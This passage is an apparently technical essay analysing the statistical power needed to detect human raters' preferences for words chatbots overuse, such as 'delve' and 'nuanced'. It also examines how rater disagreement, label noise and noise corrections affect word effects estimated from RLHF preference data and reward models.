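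Whether 1% is realistic depends on which model wrote the responses. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model continue scientific abstracts. The Instruct version, which Meta had trained further on instructions and human preferences, used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, while the Base version, without that training, used it 0.6 times. If responses are 200 words long and contain the word at most once, "nuanced" occurs in about 1% of the Instruct model's responses. It then appears in only one of the two responses in about 2% of pairs, so 170,000 comparisons would be enough. For the Base model, that happens in about one pair in 4,000, and the same calculation gives some 14 million comparisons. Preference data are therefore least informative about a word before chatbots have started to overuse it.

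The required number of judgements also grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times the data. If five words contributed equally to the 2.4 points, each would have an effect of about half a point, and detecting one of them would take 85,000 independent informative judgements.

### What small studies find

A study with too few judgements will usually miss the effect. When it does find a significant effect, the estimate will be too large, because only large estimates reach significance. With 400 judgements and a standard error of 2.5 points, an estimate has to be at least 4.9 points to be significant, which is twice the assumed true effect. The next table shows the consequences for a true preference of 52.4%.

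| Independent informative judgements | Comparisons if the word separates 1% of pairs | Standard error (points) | Power | Average exaggeration of significant estimates | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 8% | 5.0 times | 10% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 16% | 2.6 times | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 | 33% | 1.7 times | under 0.1% |
| 3,400 | 340,000 | 0.9 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |

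The last two columns show what Gelman and Carlin propose reporting alongside power. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average factor by which significant results overestimate the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant results in the wrong direction. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%.

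Their main example involves effects about as large as word effects. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for everyone else. The 8-point difference was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points, but earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of around one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and exaggerate the effect eightfold on average. If it were 0.3 points, those figures would be about 40% and 25-fold. The survey was large enough to detect an effect of 8 points, but too small for the effects that earlier research had found.

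The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study, because a significant estimate from a small study is likely to be inflated and would make the study look more powerful than it was. The 2.4 points used here are a published estimate from a single experiment, so they may also be too high, in which case the sample sizes above are too low.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these error rates are. Lakens et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, criticize them and recommend testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size worth caring about, and reporting either a bias-adjusted estimate or the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would reach significance. Even Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he would not typically use the tools himself, because he prefers not to summarize results by significance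 at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising because the original article recommends the calculations so firmly. For word effects, the critical effect size provides much of the same information without requiring a guess about the true effect. For example, a study in which only estimates of 4.9 points or more could reach significance was unsuited to finding an effect of 2.4.

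An experiment in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* had roughly this little power. It tested 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, including "delve", "intricate" and "surpassing". For each of 30 scientific papers, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote one abstract with at least three of these words and one without any. Each of 201 participants from India judged five of these pairs and ten distractor pairs that contained none of the words. After exclusions for failed attention checks and implausibly fast answers, 607 ratings of the 30 test pairs remained, about 20 per pair, considerably fewer than planned.

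Their planned test compared these ratings with 1,215 ratings of distractors. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). Even if all the ratings were independent, the test would have had a standard error of about 2.5 points and 16% power to detect a 2.4-point preference. The distractor abstracts were labeled at random, so their true split was 50%, and estimating it from data only added noise. Testing against exactly 50% would have raised the power to about 22%.

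While generating the abstracts, the researchers noticed that many had "delve" in the first sentence, so they split the critical pairs into 15 with such an opening and 15 without. In an exploratory model, participants chose the abstract without the words about 58% of the time when its rival opened with "delve" (p = 0.023). For the other pairs, they leaned slightly the other way, but not significantly. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.6 points for the "delve" pairs, so only an estimate of 7 points or more could have been significant. The 8-point estimate is therefore probably too high, though participants may well dislike "delve". The paper acknowledges that forcing the words into an abstract may also have made the text worse. "Surpasses", for example, doesn't fit a summary that mentions nothing being exceeded. In slides for a 2025 talk on *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*,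 the researchers concluded that there had been "virtually no chance" of conclusive experimental results, and they announced a follow-up.

### What theory adds for neural reward models

A neural reward model has no coefficient for "delve", so the formula 2/√*m* doesn't apply to it directly. The network may do better than the formula because its base model represents similar words in similar ways, so labels on responses with "explore" can inform the score of responses with "delve". But the network can also assign "delve" an effect that belongs to "explore", so the reduction in variance comes with some bias.

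Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove how fast the overall error of such a network falls as labels accumulate. They measure error by regret. For each prompt, take the response that the estimated model scores highest, and note how much less true reward it has than the best available response. Regret is the average of that loss over prompts. Under some regularity conditions, and with probability at least 1−δ, it is at most of the order

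$$\left(d^{\beta}N^{-\frac{\beta}{d+2\beta}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)^{\frac{1}{3-2\alpha}}$$

*N* is the number of comparisons, *d* is the number of dimensions of the input, and β is the smoothness of the true reward function. α ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly raters prefer the best response to the alternatives. When α is close to 1, raters are rarely split almost evenly between the best response and another.

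For example, with *d* = 10 and β = 2, the first term is proportional to *N*^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many comparisons. Halving the error in a single regression coefficient would take only four times as many. If α is close to 1, the bound on regret halves along with the first term. If raters have no clear preferences, the outer exponent is one third, and halving the bound takes about two million times as many comparisons.

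Even the smallest GPT-2 has an internal representation with 768 dimensions, according to Liu and colleagues, and with *d* that large the bound guarantees practically nothing. Reward models may still learn from realistic amounts of data, because the bound has to hold for every reward function of a given smoothness, and human preferences may depend on far fewer dimensions than the representation has. The theorem also lets the depth of the network grow with the square root of *N*. For a network of fixed size, Luo and colleagues split the error into a part due to having finitely many labels and a part due to the network's inability to represent the true reward exactly. More labels reduce only the first part.

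The more serious limitation is that regret hardly depends on the effect of any single word. A model's estimate of the effect of "delve" can be off by 0.1 logit and the model will still have zero regret if the best response to each prompt leads by more than that. Clear preferences also improve the bound on regret but provide less information about a word's coefficient. A dataset can therefore be very good for training a chatbot but poor for measuring what raters think of a word.

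### When the same raters and pairs recur

So far every judgement has counted as independent, but in real datasets one rater labels many pairs, and several raters may label the same pair. If the judgements come in groups of *k*, and any two judgements in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent judgements by a factor known as the design effect:

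$$\text{design effect}=1+(k-1)\rho$$

The formula comes from the variance of a sum of *k* judgements. Each judgement contributes its own variance, and each of the *k*(*k*−1) ordered pairs contributes ρ times that variance. Dividing the total by the variance for *k* independent judgements gives 1 + (*k*−1)ρ.

Even a very small correlation between judgements by the same rater matters when each rater labels many pairs. Suppose that 17 raters each judge 200 informative pairs, for the required total of 3,400, and that their preference for the word varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For choices near an even split, this corresponds to ρ = 0.01. The design effect is then about 3, so the 3,400 judgements carry about as much information as 1,140 independent ones. Collecting more labels from the same people helps less and less. With 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI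 hired for InstructGPT, the differences between raters alone contribute 5/√40 = 0.8 points to the standard error, however many pairs they label. The total standard error has to stay below 0.86 points for 80% power to detect a 2.4-point preference in the wider population of raters.

The rankings that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT create another kind of group. If a contractor ranks nine responses and only one contains the word, eight of the resulting pairs are informative, but all eight depend on where the contractor placed that response. If all nine responses are equally good, that response beats both of two given rivals a third of the time, compared with a quarter if the two outcomes were independent. This makes ρ one third and the design effect 3.3, so the eight pairs contain about as much information as 2.4 independent ones.

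In experiments, raters and pairs usually cross, meaning that each rater judges many of the pairs and each pair goes to many of the raters. For an average over *N* judgements by *J* raters on *I* pairs, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N}$$

σ²_pair is the variance of the true preference from one pair to the next, σ²_rater the variance from one rater to the next, and σ²_noise whatever is left. More ratings on the same pairs reduce only the last term, or the last two if the ratings come from new people.

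If pairs cost nothing to make, it is therefore best to have each judged once and spend the budget on as many different pairs as possible. If one more pair costs as much to prepare as *c* ratings, then minimizing the first and last terms for a fixed budget gives the best number of ratings per pair:

$$n=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}}$$

Researchers also need repeated ratings of some pairs to measure how far raters agree. With a single rating per pair, they can't tell whether a surprising choice reflects the pair or the rater.

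### The experiment behind the 52.4%

Juzek and Ward designed their second experiment to get around the problem of rare words. They wrote that the ideal test would use tens of thousands of randomly generated pairs, but that detecting a subtle effect this way would take an extraordinary number of ratings. So they made pairs that differed as much as possible in the relevant words. They first listed the words that Llama 3.2 Instruct used more than Llama 3.2 Base. Then they had the Instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 scientific abstracts, discarded any that contained well-known chatbot words such as "delve", and scored the rest by how many listed words they contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. They kept the 30 abstracts with the largest gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions, and matched each pair for length.

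The study recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and asked each to judge 20 of the 30 pairs. It excluded 158 people for failing attention checks, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too few items. The remaining 213 people gave 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair and 19 per person.

Participants chose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test against an even split gave a statistic of 9.4 (p < 0.01), which Juzek and Ward describe as a highly significant preference. This test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent. Under that assumption, the standard error is 0.79 percentage points, so the result is about three standard errors from 50%.

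They also fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows for variation between participants and between pairs. Its intercept, the estimated average preference, was 0.524, with z = 33.20 and p < 0.001. But this z-value tests whether the preference differs from 0, as if the alternative were that nobody ever chose the word-rich version. The paper doesn't report a test against 0.5, though the published numbers are enough to work one out:

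$$\text{SE}=\frac{0.524}{33.20}=0.0158,\qquad z=\frac{0.524-0.5}{0.0158}\approx1.5$$

The two-sided p-value is about 0.13, and the 95% interval runs from 49.3% to 55.5%. Even a one-sided test, which one could defend because the hypothesis had a direction, gives about 0.06. The standard error is twice that of the chi-square test, which means a design effect of about 4. The 4,039 ratings therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

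Most of the increase comes from the small number of pairs. Juzek and Ward report a variance of 0.006 between pairs, which means the true preference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 7.7 points (√0.006 = 0.077), three times the average effect. They call this variance low, and it is low compared with the variance of 0.25 for a single choice. If the preferences follow a normal distribution around 52.4%, raters would prefer the version with fewer of the words in about 38% of such pairs. With only 30 pairs, this variation alone contributes 7.7/√30 = 1.4 points to the standard error, and adding participants would not remove it.

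The reported variance between participants, 0.104, is hard to believe. Dividing it by 213 people and adding the other terms would give a standard error of about 2.7 points and an interval from 47% to 58%, making the estimate less certain still. But a variance that large implies that participants' own rates of choosing the word-rich version had a standard deviation of 32 points, so many of them would have strongly favoured or strongly avoided these words. It also doesn't fit the reported log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the data. On data like these, the log-likelihood should be about −2,900 for a model with a variance of 0.006 between pairs and none between participants, and around −2,100 with a participant variance of 0.104. The paper reports −2,903.5. Perhaps the software treated each participant as a new person for every pair, in which case it could not have separated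 differences between people from ordinary noise. If so, the standard error of 0.0158 includes no allowance for stable differences between participants and is, if anything, too small. Refitting the model to the individual ratings, with participants crossed with pairs, would settle whether participants differ this much.

The evidence that participants leaned towards the word-rich versions in these particular 30 pairs is fairly good, because variation between pairs doesn't matter if the claim is only about those pairs. But Juzek and Ward want to explain why chatbots overuse such words in general, so they have to treat the 30 pairs as a sample. With a true standard error of 1.58 points, the chi-square test would give a significant result about a third of the time even if the average preference over all such pairs were exactly 50%. The data are compatible with both the 2.4-point preference that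 the hypothesis predicts and no average preference.

More pairs would have helped a great deal. If the noise variance is about 0.244 (0.25 minus the variance between pairs), the best number of ratings per pair is about six when a new pair costs as much as one rating, and 20 when it costs as much as ten. The actual 135 ratings per pair would be optimal only if each new pair cost as much as about 450 ratings. The same 4,039 ratings, spread over some 460 pairs with about nine each, would have given 80% power to detect a 2.4-point preference, leaving aside differences between participants. But Juzek and Ward had picked the 30 pairs with the strongest contrast out of 50. A set of hundreds would probably have included many pairs with weaker contrasts and had a smaller average effect, unless they had started from many more abstracts.

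After seeing the data, Juzek and Ward noticed a difference that they had not planned to test. When the word-rich version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Together with the overall average, these percentages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. The gap of 7.9 points is roughly 2.2 standard errors, once the variation between pairs is taken from the mixed model. That would be modest evidence if "nuanced" had been the only word under consideration, and it is weaker because many other words could have caught the researchers' attention. (Testing many words at once has its own corrections.)

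Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stuck out to participants, as "delve" seems to have done in the earlier experiment, and they say that more data is needed to establish this. The contrast also complicates the main result, because "nuanced" had the largest weight of any word on their list, so its pairs should have shown the strongest preference for the word-rich version, but they showed the opposite. An experiment on pairs that differ only in "nuanced" could test the explanation. If raters really choose the version with the word 46.6% of the time, about 1,700 independent judgements would give 80% power. But this result was singled out because it was unusual, so the true preference is probably closer to 50%, which would require more judgements.

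## What does disagreement between raters do to the estimate?

When two raters choose differently on the same pair, there are three likely reasons. They may see so little difference between the responses that either rater could have made the opposite choice, which makes the pair a near-tie. One of them may have chosen against their own considered preference through a slip, haste or inattention, which is label noise. Or they may have stable preferences that differ, which is rater heterogeneity. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of disagreement in language data, similarly distinguishes random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn.

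Slips, heterogeneity and near-ties look the same in a list of chosen and rejected responses, but their consequences for a word's estimated effect differ. Slips usually shrink it. Heterogeneity can hide large effects of opposite sign behind a small average. Near-ties do neither, because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference labels. A user wants an outdoor running routine, and both responses are clarifying questions, one about the kind of running that interests them and the other about the kind of program they are looking for. Across ten reward models, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.003 logit. Raters will split about evenly on such a pair without anyone making a mistake, and evenly matched pairs are the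 most informative ones for a word's effect.

### How slips shrink an effect

Suppose all raters share the same considered preference on every pair, and each recorded choice is the opposite of that preference with probability ε, whatever the pair. Let *P* be the share of informative pairs on which raters really prefer the response with the word, and *P*′ the share of recorded choices that go to it. Then

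$$P'=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P'-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)$$

If each preference label is flipped with probability ε, the expected preference rate's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1−2ε. Near 50%, effects measured in logits shrink by the same factor. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the same relation but allows each comparison to have its own flip rate.

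Nobody observes ε, but under these assumptions we can work it out from the agreement rate *A*, which is how often two raters make the same choice on the same pair. They agree if neither slips or both do:

$$A=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A-1=(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

Slips at rate ε multiply the measured effect by 1−2ε but hardly change its standard error, since a choice near an even split has almost the same variance with or without them. The number of labels needed to detect the effect therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1−2ε)², which equals 1/(2*A*−1), where *A* is the rate at which two raters agree.

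If raters agree 73% of the time, ε is about 16%, and a considered preference of 52.4% shows up as 51.6% of recorded choices. Detecting that preference takes about 7,400 independent informative judgements, 2.2 times the 3,400 needed without rater error. At 63% agreement, ε is about 25%, the recorded share is 51.2%, and the study needs about 13,000 judgements, 3.8 times the number needed without rater error.

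The 52.4% that Juzek and Ward measured already comes from recorded choices, so it needs no correction for shrinkage if the target is what people choose when they sit down to rate. Slips are part of that behaviour. The correction applies only when estimating what the same people would prefer on careful reflection. With 73% agreement, and if slips caused all the disagreement, dividing the 2.4 points above 50% by 0.68 gives a considered preference of about 53.5%.

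This correction assumes that raters disagree because of slips. Raters who made no slips would also agree 73% of the time if each had an 84% chance of choosing the better response in every pair. The Bradley–Terry coefficient would then need no correction, and dividing it by 0.68 would inflate it by almost half.

The factor 1−2ε also holds only near an even split. If raters choosing carefully would prefer one response 90% of the time for reasons other than the word, a flip rate of 16% reduces a word effect of 0.1 logit to about 0.035, because ε limits how high the recorded log-odds can rise.

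Rating errors are a more serious problem when their probability depends on the pair, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes it does. Flipping 16% of choices at random has the same effect as having raters ignore the text and toss a coin on 32% of pairs. Suppose that raters instead choose the longer response on those pairs, and that the word occurs in the longer response 60% of the time. If careful raters would choose the response with the word 52.4% of the time, the data would show 54.8%, rather than the 51.6% that coin tosses would produce. The apparent effect would double, from 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points above 50%, and collecting more labels from the same raters would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

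### What measured agreement shows

Published agreement rates vary widely. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement between human raters on 300 samples, compared with 60% to 75% elsewhere. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite 76% for a dataset of summaries. For HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues cite about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people judged pairs from HH-RLHF and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

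These rates compare different people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people agree with themselves. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Each comparison was between two chatbot responses to the participant's own query, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Participants preferred the same response 68.0% of the time.

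| Comparison | Agreement | ε if slips were the only cause | Labels needed, relative to no slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in *TaP* | about 80% | 11% | 1.7 times |
| Summaries | 76% | 14% | 1.9 times |
| InstructGPT contractors | 73% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| Same person, three days later | 68% | 20% | 2.8 times |
| HH-RLHF, researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 25% | 3.8 times |
| HH-RLHF, Wu's participants and existing labels | 56% | 33% | 8.2 times |

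The last two columns are hypothetical. The gap between the first and last rows doesn't necessarily mean that one group was more careful, because agreement also depends on the pairs. Shen and colleagues note that agreement falls when the two responses are similar in quality. They found that HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model.

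The repeated comparisons suggest that near-ties and slips account for a good deal of the disagreement, since stable differences in taste can't explain why a person would contradict themselves. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", as one would expect if near-ties caused some of the disagreement. But the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the interval around the overall repeat rate of 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, even before allowing for the 75 comparisons coming from only ten people.

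In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion using two larger datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four raters, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each with three to five. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

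The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was the most common cause, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, followed in HelpSteer2 by formatting (32%). Unclear prompts were a cause in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses, which some raters may overlook or take less seriously than others, were a cause in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes by raters.

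They are probably right that a single "noise rate" misdescribes these data, but their method can't establish how much of the disagreement is stable. They left out pairs on which raters gave only ties or slight preferences, which removed many near-ties before the analysis. A reader can tell from a large difference in length why two people might disagree about a pair of responses, but not whether either of them would make the same choice next week. Finding that out would take repeated ratings by the same people, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but with far more than ten participants.

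Another way to measure how firmly people hold their preferences is to change their answers and see whether they notice. In Wu's experiment, participants chose between two responses and then had to justify the choice. On four of their 20 trials, the page showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They noticed in only 9% of 200 such trials. In 21% they defended the substituted response by citing its actual content, and in 34.5% they gave reasons that fitted the one they had originally chosen. This shows that many preferences are weak or soon forgotten, but not that the labels were wrong, because participants chose before the swap.

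*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds no small group of careless raters behind the noise in a dataset of judgements about harm, so developers could not remove the noise by excluding a few people. The paper measures a rater's inconsistency by comparing the variation in their judgements within a theme with a random baseline, and this measure varied continuously across raters.

### Raters who want different things

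Suppose every rater leans faintly towards a word, with an effect of 0.1 logit. They will choose the response with the word about 52.4% of the time. Now suppose that 60% of raters like the word, with an effect of +0.5 logit, and 40% dislike it just as much. The first group chooses it 62.2% of the time and the second 37.8%, so the overall share is

$$0.6\times0.622+0.4\times0.378=0.524$$

A reward model trained on either population would learn the same small positive effect, which is a fair description of everyone in the first population but of nobody in the second. A chatbot trained with the second population's reward model would use the word a little more with everyone, including the 40% who dislike it.

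The agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two populations, because two randomly chosen raters agree on 50.1% of otherwise evenly matched pairs in both. A dataset with one label per person can't distinguish them either, however large it is, because each label is an independent draw with a 52.4% chance of favouring the word in both populations.

A faint lean shared by all raters can be distinguished from a split into two camps only when the same person judges several informative pairs. With two pairs each, raters choose the same way both times (for the word or against it) in 50.1% of cases if they all share the lean, and in 53.0% if there are two camps. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 2,400 raters. With 19 pairs each, about the number in Juzek and Ward's experiment, a couple of hundred raters would be enough. Each rater's share of choices for the word would then vary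 with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points from chance alone if they all share the lean, and 16 points if there are two camps.

Few public datasets let researchers study disagreement between raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on four that have several annotations per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. These show how evenly raters split on a pair, but researchers also need to know which annotations came from the same person. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to release annotator-level preferences, and notes that HelpSteer2 at first released only average scores and added individual ones later.

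Differences between raters also shrink the coefficient in a pooled logistic regression, which treats all labels as if they came from a single rater. In the example with two camps, the average of the individual effects is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 logit and the pooled coefficient is 0.098, so the shrinkage is negligible. With effects of +3 and −3, the average is 0.6 logit but the pooled coefficient is only 0.37. This happens because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so strong preferences affect the pooled share of choices less than they affect the average of the logits.

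Disagreement about other features of the responses can shrink a word's coefficient even if every rater values the word equally. Suppose the word is worth +0.1 logit to every rater, but raters' preferences between the two responses also vary for other reasons, such as length, with a standard deviation of 2 logits. The pooled coefficient for the word is then about 0.065. Raters who care a lot about length would make the same choice with or without the word, so it changes fewer choices. Here too, the right number depends on the target, with 0.065 correct for the population's choices and 0.1 for the typical individual's.

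Many developers combine several ratings of a pair into a majority vote before training, which exaggerates the word's effect. If each of five raters has a 52.4% chance of choosing the response with the word, the majority chooses it 54.5% of the time. A reward model trained on these votes will learn nearly twice the effect that the word has on a single rater.

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. For held-out pairs on which raters largely agreed, the average predicted chance of the chosen response winning was 79% with majority labels (a score gap of about 1.3 logits) and 67% with individual labels (about 0.7 logits). Even with individual labels, the models' predicted preferences were about as strong when raters had diverged as when they had agreed, so the size of a score gap is a poor guide to how much raters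 agree.

### Noise rates that depend on a model

Some researchers try to estimate label noise without having the pairs rated again. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit responses, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

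The classifier seems to have judged each response as good or bad in isolation, so it would be a mistake to read these figures as the share of choices that raters got wrong. HH-RLHF contributes 321,600 samples to the calculation, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, and Pan and colleagues' method evaluates responses one at a time. A chosen response only has to be better than its rival, so if both are poor, the classifier may well contradict the "chosen" label even though the rater chose correctly.

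Other methods give different rates. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders and found that, for about 25% of the pairs, the models' average score was higher for the response the rater had rejected. *RLTHF* (2025) uses its own model to flag 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of summaries. A researcher would have to multiply a word's estimated effect by 2 if they took 25% as ε, and by 4.5 if they took 39%.

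Some evidence suggests that many of the flagged labels are poor. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation data again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models scored the preferred response furthest above the rejected one, on 54.4% of the pairs where they scored the two almost equally, and on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where they scored the preferred response furthest below the rejected one. In *RLTHF*, chatbots trained with the flagged labels reversed improved more than chatbots trained on the original labels.

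Language models may share preferences that many people don't. In *TaP*, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among humans. If a rater dislikes a typical chatbot word and chooses accordingly, the reward models and GPT-4 may both score that choice as a mistake. Reversing such labels before estimating the word's effect would replace the raters' preference with the models'.

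### Corrections for noise

Label smoothing is the simplest way to make training less sensitive to wrong labels. It treats each label as correct with probability 1−α:

$$\text{loss}=-(1-\alpha)\log p-\alpha\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is the predicted chance that the chosen response wins. Wang and colleagues found that softer labels helped a reward model trained on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly fell to zero and the model picked up surface patterns.

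For someone who wants to recover a word's effect, label smoothing makes the shrinkage worse. If a share *P*′ of recorded choices favours the word, the prediction that minimizes the smoothed loss is

$$p=\tfrac12+(1-2\alpha)\left(P'-\tfrac12\right)$$

If raters slip on 16% of comparisons, a considered preference of 52.4% falls to 51.6% in the labels. Training with α = 0.1 lowers it further, to 51.3% in the model's predictions.

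A loss that does undo the shrinkage comes from work on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{as labeled})-\varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, the numerator equals 1−2ε times the loss on clean labels, because the terms for the reversed preference cancel. Dividing by 1−2ε gives the clean loss. The same formula works for a reward model, but it doesn't recover the information lost to flipped labels. For a small effect, the estimate and its standard error are both multiplied by 1/(1−2ε), so the correction doesn't make the result more significant. The correction also needs a value for ε. The *Guide* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real data, which would mean multiplying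 a small effect by 1.1 to 1.7.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu try to find the individual flipped labels. Their method gives each comparison a weight, lowers it if the fitted model contradicts the label, and reverses the label if the contradiction is strong enough. They also prove how little a single label can reveal. Even if the true score gap *d* is known, and a flip is as likely as not, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability

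$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Raters would choose the worse response 12% of the time when the gap is 2 logits and 47.5% of the time when it is 0.1. Finding every flipped label among 10,000 comparisons would take gaps of about 9 logits, at which raters would choose the better response 99.99% of the time. Flips on evenly matched pairs, which contain most of the information about a word, are therefore almost impossible to detect with one label per pair. In a language-model experiment with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the method had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Win rate measures the quality of a chatbot's responses, so this isn't evidence that the method recovers the effects of particular words.

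Near-ties need a different remedy, which is to ask raters how strong their preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses labels on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model learns thresholds along the gap between two responses' scores, so that a small gap makes a weak preference or a tie the most likely label. Near-ties can then be labelled as such in the training data, whereas binary labels would record them as wins.

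### Experiments with swapped labels

Wu tested how label noise affects reward models by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, leaving the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. He trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) with five seeds per condition and Gemma-2-2B (two billion parameters) with three.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen response higher, fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%. At 50% the labels contain no information, and accuracy was at chance. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell much faster. By Wu's fitted curves, it halved at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. The factor 1−2ε would halve it at 25%, which is roughly right but doesn't match either model.

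Shen and colleagues ran similar tests on four preference datasets and concluded that all four were "extremely noise invariant". With 30% of labels flipped, reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels at random and found that performance with 25% replaced matched the clean baseline. (A random replacement is milder than a flip, since it often lands on the correct side. On a seven-point scale, replacing 25% of labels puts only about 11% on the wrong side.)

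These findings don't rule out large damage to word effects, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Suppose flipping 30% of the labels shrinks every score gap to 40% of its size. A gap of 1 logit becomes 0.4, but the same response still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. A word effect of 0.1 logit becomes 0.04, and detecting it takes more than six times as many labels. Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage. As they added noise, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most stayed on the correct side.

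The percentages of retained accuracy also understate the loss, because random guessing is right 50% of the time. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model kept 78.9% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF. If its accuracy started at 70%, it fell to about 55%, and the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

Compression sometimes improves calibration. For models trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident. Word effects estimated from such a model would overstate how often a word changes a choice, so shrinking them somewhat would make them more accurate.

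Noise can also change which features a model rewards, which is harder to reconcile with the simple formula. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels, 0.22 with both 10% and 20% swaps, 0.29 with 30%, and 0.15 with 50%. Wu writes that the correlation rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% swaps, but the 0.39 is a rank (Spearman) correlation, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

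The rise up to 30% swaps still shows that the effect of length shrank less than the other effects, if it shrank at all. If noise had shrunk every effect by the same factor, the correlation with length would have stayed at 0.16. It rose to 0.29, which means length accounts for about 8% of the variance in scores, up from under 3%. At 50% swaps, the model could learn nothing from the raters' choices, yet its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length, presumably because of the base model and the training process.

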